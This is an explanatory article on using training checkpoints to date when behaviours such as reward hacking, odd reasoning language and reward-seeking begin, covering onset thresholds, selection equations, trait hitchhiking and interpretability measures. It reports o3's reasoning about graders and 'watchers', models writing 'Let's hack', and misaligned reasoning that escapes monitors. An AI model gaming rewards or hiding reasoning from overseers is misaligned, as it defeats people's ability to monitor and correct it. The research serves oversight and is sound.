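# Comparing training checkpoints to find when strange behaviours begin in AI models

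## Training runs, checkpoints and what counts as the start of a behaviour

Developers train a large language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small updates. They periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A researcher who has several checkpoints from one run can give each the same test to see when a behaviour appeared. Researchers have lately used checkpoints to look for the origin of the strange reasoning that some models write after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its attempts according to their scores.

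An unreleased version of OpenAI's model o3 wrote "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test" during a test in which it had to hand a copy of its survey answers to a fictional safety board. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published the line in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. The phrase "makes illusions" has no obvious meaning here, but the rest is intelligible and refers to a reward that isn't part of the survey's story. This version is a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning, before o3 had any safety training. When in training did the model start to write like this?

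Knowing when a behaviour began might help a developer decide what to do about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests going back to an earlier checkpoint if a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, which only works if someone knows how far back to go. The timing can also change which cause seems most likely. The released o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and reinforcement learning was the obvious explanation. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Schoen reported that checkpoints from before safety training lacked the extreme repetition, although word meanings had already drifted. The repetition and the drift therefore seem to have started at different stages. Participants still disagree about why the drift happened, and some blame a poor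 starting point or bugs in OpenAI's set-up.

### The stages of a run

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The later stages vary, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a typical order. Mid-training follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data. The model is then trained on longer texts, which completes the base model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to imitate example answers, preference tuning teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning comes last. The Olmo team also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

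In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, and each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the outcome, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. A training step is one update of the model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each step in training R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek generated them in batches of 8,192 and spread each batch over 16 updates, so even a complete log of the run contains new samples of the model's behaviour only every 16 steps.

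Chance affects the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts. Two runs of the same recipe differ because of their seeds, the sets of random starting choices, and sometimes a behaviour appears in one run but not the other.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples makes the chain of thought more like those examples. Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only the outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that plain RLVR therefore sets no limit on language drift, the movement of a model's wording away from ordinary human usage.

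A model doesn't write down all of its reasoning. While it processes a token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. Researchers treat activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they call a direction in that space a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable concept. Shorter reasoning can stay in the activations. However, Korbak and colleagues explain that in the transformer, the standard design for language models, a long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the written text, because the activations for a single token allow only a limited number of steps in sequence.

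### Opaque reasoning and undesired reasoning

The o3 sample is odd in two ways that need different measurements. First, its wording is partly opaque. Reasoning can be opaque because an outside reader cannot follow it (poor legibility), because it reads well but misreports what determined the answer (poor faithfulness), or because the model never wrote it down. Second, the sample shows a concern with reward, which is undesired reasoning. A model's reasoning can be readable even when it is pursuing the wrong goal. Korbak and colleagues cite models that write "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought.

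A monitor that reads the text can date undesired reasoning only as long as the model writes it in words the monitor understands. In o3's training run, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever was overseeing or grading the model. Spotting this change took extensive manual review, and a list of suspicious keywords drawn up beforehand would have missed it. If such reasoning later disappears from the text, the model may have dropped it, or may have started doing it opaquely, without writing it down.

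The readability of a model's reasoning is hard to score even when the weights stay the same. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) gave DeepSeek's R1 a mean illegibility score of 4.30, where a higher score means less readable. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same model through a different hosting company for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* and got 2.28. The original author accepted that a bad hosting set-up had contaminated the first result. If the two scores had come from different checkpoints, the difference would have looked like a dramatic change during training.

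### Four dates for one behaviour

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give a definition of onset that carries over to most behaviours. They apply it to reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Let H_t be the share of rollouts at step t that show the behaviour, and choose a threshold τ. Then

t_τ = min{t : H_t ≥ τ}

The onset is the first step at which the share reaches the threshold. It depends on the measure and the threshold, so the statement that a behaviour "began at step 3,000" is incomplete without them. For runs that never reach the threshold, Deng and colleagues record the last step, T, as the onset, so an onset of T can mean that the share had not reached the threshold by the end of the run.

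People who ask when a behaviour began may mean any of four dates. First occurrence is the step at which the model first produces the behaviour in any rollout. First detection is when a person or monitor first identifies it, which depends as much on how the model is monitored as on the model itself. Dominance is the onset at τ = 0.5, the threshold used in *SimHack*, when at least half of all rollouts show the behaviour. The fourth is the appearance of an internal precursor, such as a feature the behaviour relies on, and this precursor may exist long before the behaviour appears in the output. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that the later stages of training change how models read out what they represent. If so, a behaviour could start without any new representation.

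A behaviour can first occur long before it becomes common, as the use of "wait" in DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) put 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found "Aha" and "wait" in its answers before any of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had taken place. During that training, "wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek described this sudden rise, as the model went back over its own working, as an "aha moment". The counts from that run alone would suggest that the habit was a late product of reinforcement learning. Some of the spike may also come from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens and both response length and accuracy jumped.

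Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through Olmo 3, where every stage is open, using a threshold of 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. The rate was 0.04 after pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, a rise that coincides with the addition of reasoning traces to the data. In the RL-Zero run it climbed from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900. A threshold of 0.05 puts the onset in mid-training, while a threshold of 10 would put it in reinforcement learning. Both dates are correct, but the lower threshold is clearly better for finding where the word came from. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models without the word, and in 17 of them it stayed below the 0.05 threshold throughout. All of these studies counted words in outputs, so nobody knows when an internal precursor appeared.

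### Checkpoint spacing

Developers don't save a checkpoint at every training step because the files are large. At two bytes a weight, a model with 685 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base, takes up more than a terabyte. If the behaviour is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the onset lies somewhere between the two, and more testing of those checkpoints can't narrow the interval. This assumes that the behaviour didn't cross the threshold and fall back between earlier checkpoints.

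Checkpoints can be far apart. For OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, *Represented but misread* used the checkpoints that developers released at the end of each later training stage, which can show only the stage in which a change happened. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a training pipeline for a small OLMo 2 model with much more frequent checkpoints: every 1,000 updates in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference tuning and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's batch size, 200 steps would still include 102,400 rollouts.

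A researcher who wants to date the onset of a behaviour more precisely can restart training from the last checkpoint before it appeared and save more often. In supervised training, the rerun should stay close to the original if it uses the same data order and optimizer state (the running averages that shape each update). This is much harder in reinforcement learning because the model samples new rollouts, which in effect turns the rerun into a run with a new random seed. The behaviour may then begin at a different point than it did in the original run.

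### Sample size

A behaviour can be present at a checkpoint and still not show up in the test. If it occurs in a share p of rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand rollouts, a test with 100 samples has a 9.5% chance of catching it, and a test with 1,000 samples has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 samples. A training run with 512 rollouts per step produces that many in six steps, so a developer who can search all the training rollouts is far more likely to find the behaviour than an outsider with a few hundred test prompts.

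The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour could be when no sample shows it. If it appears in none of 100 samples, its true rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Larger samples give a much lower limit. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from one base model, so the upper end of their interval was below 0.01 per thousand tokens.

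Rollouts are often not independent, though, because sixteen rollouts on one question tend to resemble each other. If only certain questions provoke a behaviour, the number of different questions matters more than the number of rollouts.

Small samples can also make an onset look too early, because the definition takes the first crossing and a single chance result can produce one. Suppose the true share has settled at 40% and a researcher tests each checkpoint with 100 rollouts. Each test has about a 2.7% chance of showing 50% or more, so the chance of at least one false crossing over 30 checkpoints is about 56%. Requiring the share to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row removes most of these false crossings but makes the recorded onset later.

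### When gradual change looks sudden

A behaviour can seem to arrive all at once partly because of how it is scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo discussed emergent abilities, skills that seemed to be absent in small models and present in large ones. They proposed that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, the score is roughly p^L (they acknowledge that tokens are not really independent). As p improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply at the end.

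Their argument was about model size, but the arithmetic is the same for training steps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and p rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1 over 1,000 steps:

| Step | Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 600 | 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 800 | 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 900 | 0.95 | 59.9% |
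| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

Thresholds of 1%, 10% and 50% on the exact-match score put the onset at steps 262, 589 and 867. Nothing special happens to the model at any of these steps. The share of rollouts that show a behaviour can mislead in the same way, because each rollout is usually labelled yes or no. An exploit that takes ten correct moves in a row will seem to appear suddenly and late, even if the model has been getting better at every move since the start of training.

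Schaeffer and colleagues found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error in the predicted probabilities, the jumps they had selected for study disappeared. They also generated more arithmetic questions for GPT-3 models and found that the small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had used too few questions to detect.

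The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), used intermediate checkpoints to plot scores on two multiple-choice exams against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Accuracy improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain point, and so did the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, the measure that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. The 2023 argument therefore shows that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but not that sudden changes never happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, similarly argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of examples, and if there is a mechanism behind it.

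Averaging can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a sudden change look gradual. If each run jumps at a different step, the average climbs smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that some discontinuities persist as two-peaked distributions across seeds, with runs of the same recipe clustering around either a low score or a high one and few in between.

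## Theory: how reinforcement learning makes a rare behaviour common

If a behaviour is more common in rollouts that score well, reinforcement learning makes it more frequent, so the next batch contains more examples of it to reinforce. Biologists use the same mathematics for natural selection. Even in the simplest version, a behaviour can grow steadily from step 0 and still look as if it began hundreds of steps later.

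### The selection equation

Suppose that a share p of rollouts shows some behaviour. Those rollouts earn a reward of a, and all the others earn b. Each training step multiplies the probability of every rollout by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is a learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling affects all rollouts equally, so the odds of the behaviour, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(η(a − b)) per step. If s stands for η(a − b), the reward advantage times the learning rate, then the logarithm of the odds rises by s at every step. Treating time as continuous gives

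dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from biology for two competing types. Growth in p is slow near 0 because there is little of the behaviour to reinforce, and slow near 1 because there is little else to displace.

Take a behaviour that starts in one rollout in 100,000 (p = 0.00001), with s = 0.03 per step:

| Share of rollouts | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 154 |
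| 1% | 231 |
| 10% | 311 |
| 50% | 384 |
| 90% | 457 |

On an ordinary graph the curve lies almost flat for 300 steps and then climbs from 10% to 90% in fewer than 150. The log-odds rose by the same 0.03 at every step, even though the curve looks as though something happened to the model around step 350. The onset is step 154, 231 or 384, depending on whether the threshold is 0.1%, 1% or 50%. A tester who draws 100 samples from each checkpoint has less than an even chance of seeing the behaviour at a given checkpoint until about step 218.

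These dates depend much more on s than on the starting share. Halving s doubles all of them, while a starting share ten times larger makes each date only 77 steps earlier.

The equation also helps when checkpoints are far apart. Because the log-odds follow a straight line, a developer who has measured the share at two checkpoints can estimate when it crossed any threshold between them, or extend the line back to a time when the behaviour was too rare to measure. Both estimates assume that s stayed constant.

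### How real training departs from it

The equation describes the average effect of an update, but real training uses a finite sample. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, who study reinforcement learning with several agents, point out that replicator dynamics often rely on mean-field approximations, which remove random effects. Those effects are large for a rare behaviour. In the example, the share has grown about sevenfold by step 64, but a run with 512 rollouts per step would on average have produced the behaviour only once by then. Training can't directly reinforce a rollout the model hasn't produced. If the share stays at one in 100,000 until the behaviour first appears, the average wait is 195 steps, and it could easily be 10 steps with one seed and 500 with another.

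Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that most increases expected reward, also follow a different rule from the multiplication above. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some of them take the replicator form, but the plainest one doesn't. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an alignment research group, works through the case of a policy that gives each option a score, called a logit, and chooses options with probability proportional to e raised to that score. An update changes each logit in proportion to two things: how far the option's reward exceeds the current average, and how likely the policy is to choose the option. With only two options, this works out as

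dp/dt = 2s·p²(1 − p)²

A rare behaviour therefore grows slowly at first, both because its share is small and because each update gives it only a small push. Starting from a share of 0.001%, it stays below 0.1% for 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%, compared with 40% under the selection equation, so its rise looks even more abrupt.

Developers use other algorithms on language models. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It subtracts the average reward for a group of rollouts on the same question from each rollout's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For a lone success among 16 rollouts, the division raises the advantage from 0.94 to about 3.9, which partly makes up for its rarity. A language model also has no separate logit for each behaviour. Its behaviours share weights, so reinforcing one can make another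 more or less likely, even if the other never appeared in the batch.

The two equations differ most when behaviours earn equal reward. Under the selection equation, s is zero and the behaviours' frequencies don't change. Under the plain policy gradient, Geodesic proves that if two options tie for the highest reward and a worse one exists, the more likely of the two keeps becoming more likely relative to the other. In simulations with finite samples, runs that started with the two options equally likely ended with very different mixtures, especially with small batches and a high learning rate.

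This matters for reasoning because the reward usually doesn't depend on the chain of thought or the activations. Geodesic simulated a model with an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that worked equally well on the training task. Three runs started with different proportions of the two. Their success curves in training were indistinguishable, and their behaviour differed only on other tasks. Measuring task success on the training distribution therefore couldn't show when misaligned reasoning became more common in such a run.

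Sullivan and Koller prove that plain RLVR sets no limit on language drift, but Geodesic's model suggests that a rare, odd phrase would tend to become rarer if it earned no more reward than the usual wording. To become common, it would need a reward advantage of its own, a lucky run of early samples, or an association with something else that training reinforces.

Even a behaviour that earns more reward can take a long time to become common. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work solved 80% of tasks and a hack always earned the reward. If the hack was rare enough at the start, the model first learned to work honestly and adopted the hack only with further training. In between, the reward would level off near 80%, and a developer who tested the model then could easily conclude that it had settled on the honest solution.

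### The Price equation

A rollout has many properties that have no effect on its reward, and these can spread too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price introduced into evolutionary biology in 1970. Give every rollout a score z for some trait, and let T be the average score. Let w be the factor by which one update changes a rollout's probability, so that w averages exactly 1 over the old model's rollouts. The change in the average is then

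ΔT = Cov(w, z) + E[w·Δz]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update favours rollouts that score high on the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the score of the same text. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the words alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured in the activations, because an update can change the direction in which the model represents a concept.

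Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that the phrase "let me double-check" appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40% of all answers. An update then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and each wrong answer by 0.9. The phrase now appears in 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 42%, of answers. This increase of two percentage points equals the covariance between the phrase's presence and the multiplier. The phrase becomes more common even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and the phrase may do nothing to improve the answer. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

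For a trait that is either present or absent, the selection term equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average w between rollouts with the trait and those without it. The selection equation is the special case in which that difference never changes. The Price equation holds without this assumption and for any training algorithm, but nobody can calculate w until after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore present the Price equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

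The covariance is with w, the effect of the update, not with the reward. The two are usually correlated, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model or a side effect of shared weights also affects w. A positive selection term therefore shows that the update favoured the trait, but not why.

### Tests of trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues first trained a simple lookup table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, for 2,000 GRPO updates. A hidden quality determined each action's chance of reward, and they made a trait correlate with that quality without affecting the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. Kou and colleagues' runs on base models without the word "wait" are consistent with this, as the word almost never spread.

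They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in the prompt, which was an answer suggested by the user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 updates, models whose training hints were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended with almost no tendency to follow wrong hints. The Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

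This is a weaker example of hitchhiking than it seems. The sample question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time, and copying a hint that is right 50% of the time earns more reward. The model was probably learning a useful shortcut rather than a habit that merely accompanied good answers.

The test on internal traits is closer to what a study of hidden reasoning would need. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with RLVR on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, for 20 steps with three seeds. They followed 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents, chosen by their correlation with reward before training: the five most positive, the five most negative, and five near zero. A rollout's score on each latent was that latent's highest activation anywhere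 in the text.

The autoencoder read the activations at layer 12, and training changed only later layers. Any given text therefore produced the same layer 12 activations throughout the run, which made the transmission term zero. To estimate the selection term at each step, the researchers sampled rollouts from the old checkpoint, divided each rollout's probability under the new checkpoint by its probability under the old one, and took the covariance of that ratio with the trait score. They compared the result with the change they measured in fresh rollouts.

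The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 ± 0.01, with a regression slope of 1.02 ± 0.07. Latents that began with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative one less active. These changes levelled off at around steps 3 to 5, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. Checkpoints saved every 20 steps would have missed all of that early movement.

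The close fit shows only that a researcher can estimate the covariance accurately from a manageable number of samples, because the equation is an identity when the transmission term is zero. That is useful to know, but the experiment tested it under favourable conditions. The researchers kept only latents that were active in at least 10% of samples, whereas a behaviour with a frequency of one in 100,000 would hardly ever appear among that many samples. They also froze the lower layers, which prevents the model from changing how it represents a concept, and they acknowledge that this may be impractical in realistic training.

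They also had a checkpoint for every update. Over longer gaps, some probability ratios become so large that a few rollouts would dominate the average. If each token of a 1,000-token rollout becomes 1% more likely, for example, the ratio for the whole rollout is about 21,000. But when checkpoints are close enough, the selection term can show that training has begun to favour a trait before the trait is common, which gives an earlier warning than any threshold on its frequency.

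### Which pressures, and on which traits?

A single covariance combines everything in an update that favours a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for separating and measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the paper on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The team tested the framework on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They hope that measurements will give researchers a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers will be able to identify which pressure favours a misaligned trait and remove its cause.

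The harder problem in finding when strange reasoning began is knowing which traits to measure. The equations give the direction and rate of change of a trait that someone has already named and can score, but a list of traits drawn up in advance would have missed o3's talk of a "scoreboard". Someone could compute the selection term for all 32,768 latents of an autoencoder and rank them, but they would still have to work out what the top ones meant, and the ranking would omit any concept the autoencoder had failed to capture.

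### When reward-seeking wins

Reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward and then acting on that reasoning, is one trait that theorists have named in advance. A model doesn't need this habit to score well, because it can learn what works in each training environment without any concept of reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, uses a toy model to examine when reinforcement learning would still favour reward-seeking.

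Like the selection equation, the model divides rollouts into reward-seeking ones and the rest, but it allows the reward advantage to change. Each kind of rollout has a skill, meaning the average reward it earns, which improves faster the more often the AI produces that kind. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it earns more from the start and the ordinary skill is slow to catch up, or because its own skill improves faster.

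The behaviour's advantage may fade before the behaviour becomes common. In the earlier example, suppose s starts at 0.03 but halves every 200 steps as the ordinary skill catches up. The behaviour then levels off at about 5.4%. With a constant s, it would have passed 50% at step 384.

Training in more environments can favour reward-seeking over ordinary skills. The post assumes that practice in one environment partly transfers to others. Tricks for a particular environment may transfer badly, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward could help almost anywhere, so the model practises it in every environment at once. In the post's mathematical model, adding environments has the same effect as making the skills and the habit faster to learn in a single environment. If reward-seeking begins with an advantage and transfers well while ordinary skills hardly transfer, it dominates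 above a critical number of environments. This number rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, roughly following a power law. The pattern persisted in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions about transfer, and the post lists several others that are probably unrealistic: that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for the reward-seeking version of the skill, that transfers add up, and that every rollout is entirely one kind or the other. A commenter objected that the model ignores the difficulty of learning a skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the ordinary skill in each environment, training might never produce it. The prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking is therefore a hypothesis, and the toy model is not a sound basis for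 calculating the step at which reward-seeking will appear.

According to the post, testing the theory on existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult" because researchers could not examine its assumptions one at a time. The post instead proposes building small language models in which reward-seeking has a known advantage, using supervised fine-tuning to make it common enough to study, and training the models on one environment and then on several. Researchers could then check whether the share of reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve, whether a larger advantage makes it spread faster, and whether it can start from a lower share when the environments are more varied.

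## Small and open models with a full record of checkpoints

Researchers can verify when a behaviour began only if they know what change inside the model produced it. So far they know this for a handful of small networks, most of which learned arithmetic or next-token prediction without reinforcement learning. These networks take little compute to train, so researchers can save checkpoints as often as they like and repeat the run with other random seeds.

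### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but handles new examples well only after much more training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 (for example, 100 + 50 gives 37). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They updated the model once per epoch, or pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

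By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles:

1. It converts a and b into sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
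4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and that wrong one about 1.4. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

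They turned these two tests into measures for earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

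| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore began to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to have driven the process, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never grokked.

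Nobody could have computed either measure at epoch 1,400, because the key frequencies came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when the test loss would drop, even though both measures were already changing. These limits are serious for a warning system but matter much less to someone who has a finished run and wants to know when a behaviour began.

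### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat the token that followed it. After "the cat … the", for example, it makes "cat" more likely. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it.

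Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked the formation of induction heads to a sudden improvement in models' ability to learn from earlier text in the prompt. They checked that this shift didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and saw it develop in the same way on a different dataset. Any claim about when a behaviour began needs a check like this. In R1-Zero's run, for instance, use of the word "wait" spiked around the time the maximum response length changed.

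*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked induction heads in a small transformer trained to pick the right label from its prompt. It measured each head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one, and this difference rose as the loss suddenly fell. By the end of training, the model relied almost entirely on second-layer heads to pick the label, since cutting the first-layer heads off from the output left accuracy at 99.98%. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the first-layer heads had once contributed. Researchers who measure only the final mechanism can therefore miss an earlier one that did part of the same job, and so date the start of a behaviour too late.

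Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found theoretically that the time until an induction head emerges in one simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length. If the context were twice as long, the induction head would take about four times as long to emerge.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a model's current solution is, and researchers can use it without knowing the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings work equally well.

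Suppose that the possible weights fall into regions, each surrounding a different solution. After n training examples, Bayesian inference gives each region a probability. The region's free energy, F, is the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant shared by all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the solution and λ is the LLC. The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 20, and a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. At n = 10,000 their free energies are about 5,184 and 5,361, so the simple solution is more probable. At n = 100,000 they are about 50,230 and 49,576, and the complex one is more probable. The switch happens at about n = 31,000, and it is abrupt because probability depends exponentially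 on free energy.

λ describes how quickly good settings run out near a solution. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Halving ε halves that volume if λ = 1, but cuts it by a factor of about 1,000 if λ = 10. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights do almost no harm.

To estimate λ at a checkpoint, researchers start from its weights and take many small steps that tend downhill in loss, with added noise and a constant pull back towards the checkpoint. They then calculate

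λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If there are many equally good settings nearby, the walk easily finds them and the estimate is low. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The result also depends on the settings of the walk. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes the measurement as "extremely non-trivial" and tuned those settings for stability.

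Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in its curve to divide the run into stages, then looked for changes in the model during each one:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
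| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and learns from earlier text in the prompt |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. The stages roughly coincided with changes in the model's behaviour and structure, so the LLC was not a clear early warning of them. A different measure revealed the clearest precursor in this run. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the activations, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues could look for this because they already knew which heads to examine.

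They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell. The LLC could therefore help a researcher notice that something had changed even when ordinary tests showed only progress, but it would not show them what to look for.

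### The same measure in reinforcement learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the model earns. Their proof covers an idealised Bayesian learner, and it is still unknown how closely ordinary training follows that ideal.

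They tested the idea on a network that moves a mouse around a grid to find cheese. In the illustrated run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then moved purposefully towards the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose.

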